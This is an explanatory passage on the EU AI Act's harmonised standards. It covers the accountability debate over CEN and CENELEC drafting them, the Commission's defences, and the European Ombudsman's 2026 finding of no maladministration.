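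For frontier models, the EU has in effect imposed duties before setting standards for meeting them. The Act's rules on general-purpose models already apply, but European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested harmonised standards for them. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of compliance. If a company told a European regulator that its chatbot had passed the safety tests, neither could consult a harmonised standard to see which tests it should have passed. The White House accord leaves even more open, since each company writes its own minimum standards.

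### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that sell the standards they publish. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the public should be able to see who writes their AI standards and how, because the standards will affect fundamental rights and have legal effects. It wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, and it wants public access to the committees' minutes and working documents.

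The objection is strongest where a technical choice is also a value judgement. A committee that decided whether minority-language callers needed their own pass mark would be deciding how much inequality the law tolerates. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the procedure was proper and the content matches the law. But a pass mark can look like technical content, and a word as broad as "appropriate" allows many pass marks.

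The Commission's main reply is that public bodies keep control of the result. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't protect people well enough. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited. Groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment take part with EU funding. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer group ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

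Their resources are modest, though. The EU's operating grant to the trade union confederation averages €366,000 a year for its work on standards in every field, from AI to machinery. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

Anyone can also comment during the public enquiry, but if the boards use the October 2025 shortcut to skip the formal vote on a standard, they won't deal with those comments until the next version. A disability organisation might point out a serious flaw, and the Commission could still cite the uncorrected version and give it legal effect.

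The two sides also disagree about secrecy. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes before then would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission may be right about the law, but people who want to influence a standard need to see the discussion before the text is final.

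The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and gives the finished standards a meaningful review. Anjinho still encouraged it to press those bodies to be more transparent, and made several non-binding suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

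Another answer to the objection is to divide the work differently. Legislators or a health ministry could decide what share of cardiac arrests an emergency system is allowed to miss and which groups need separate protection, and engineers could then write the test. Politicians would have to say how many missed arrests they would accept, which may be one reason the Act says "appropriate" instead.
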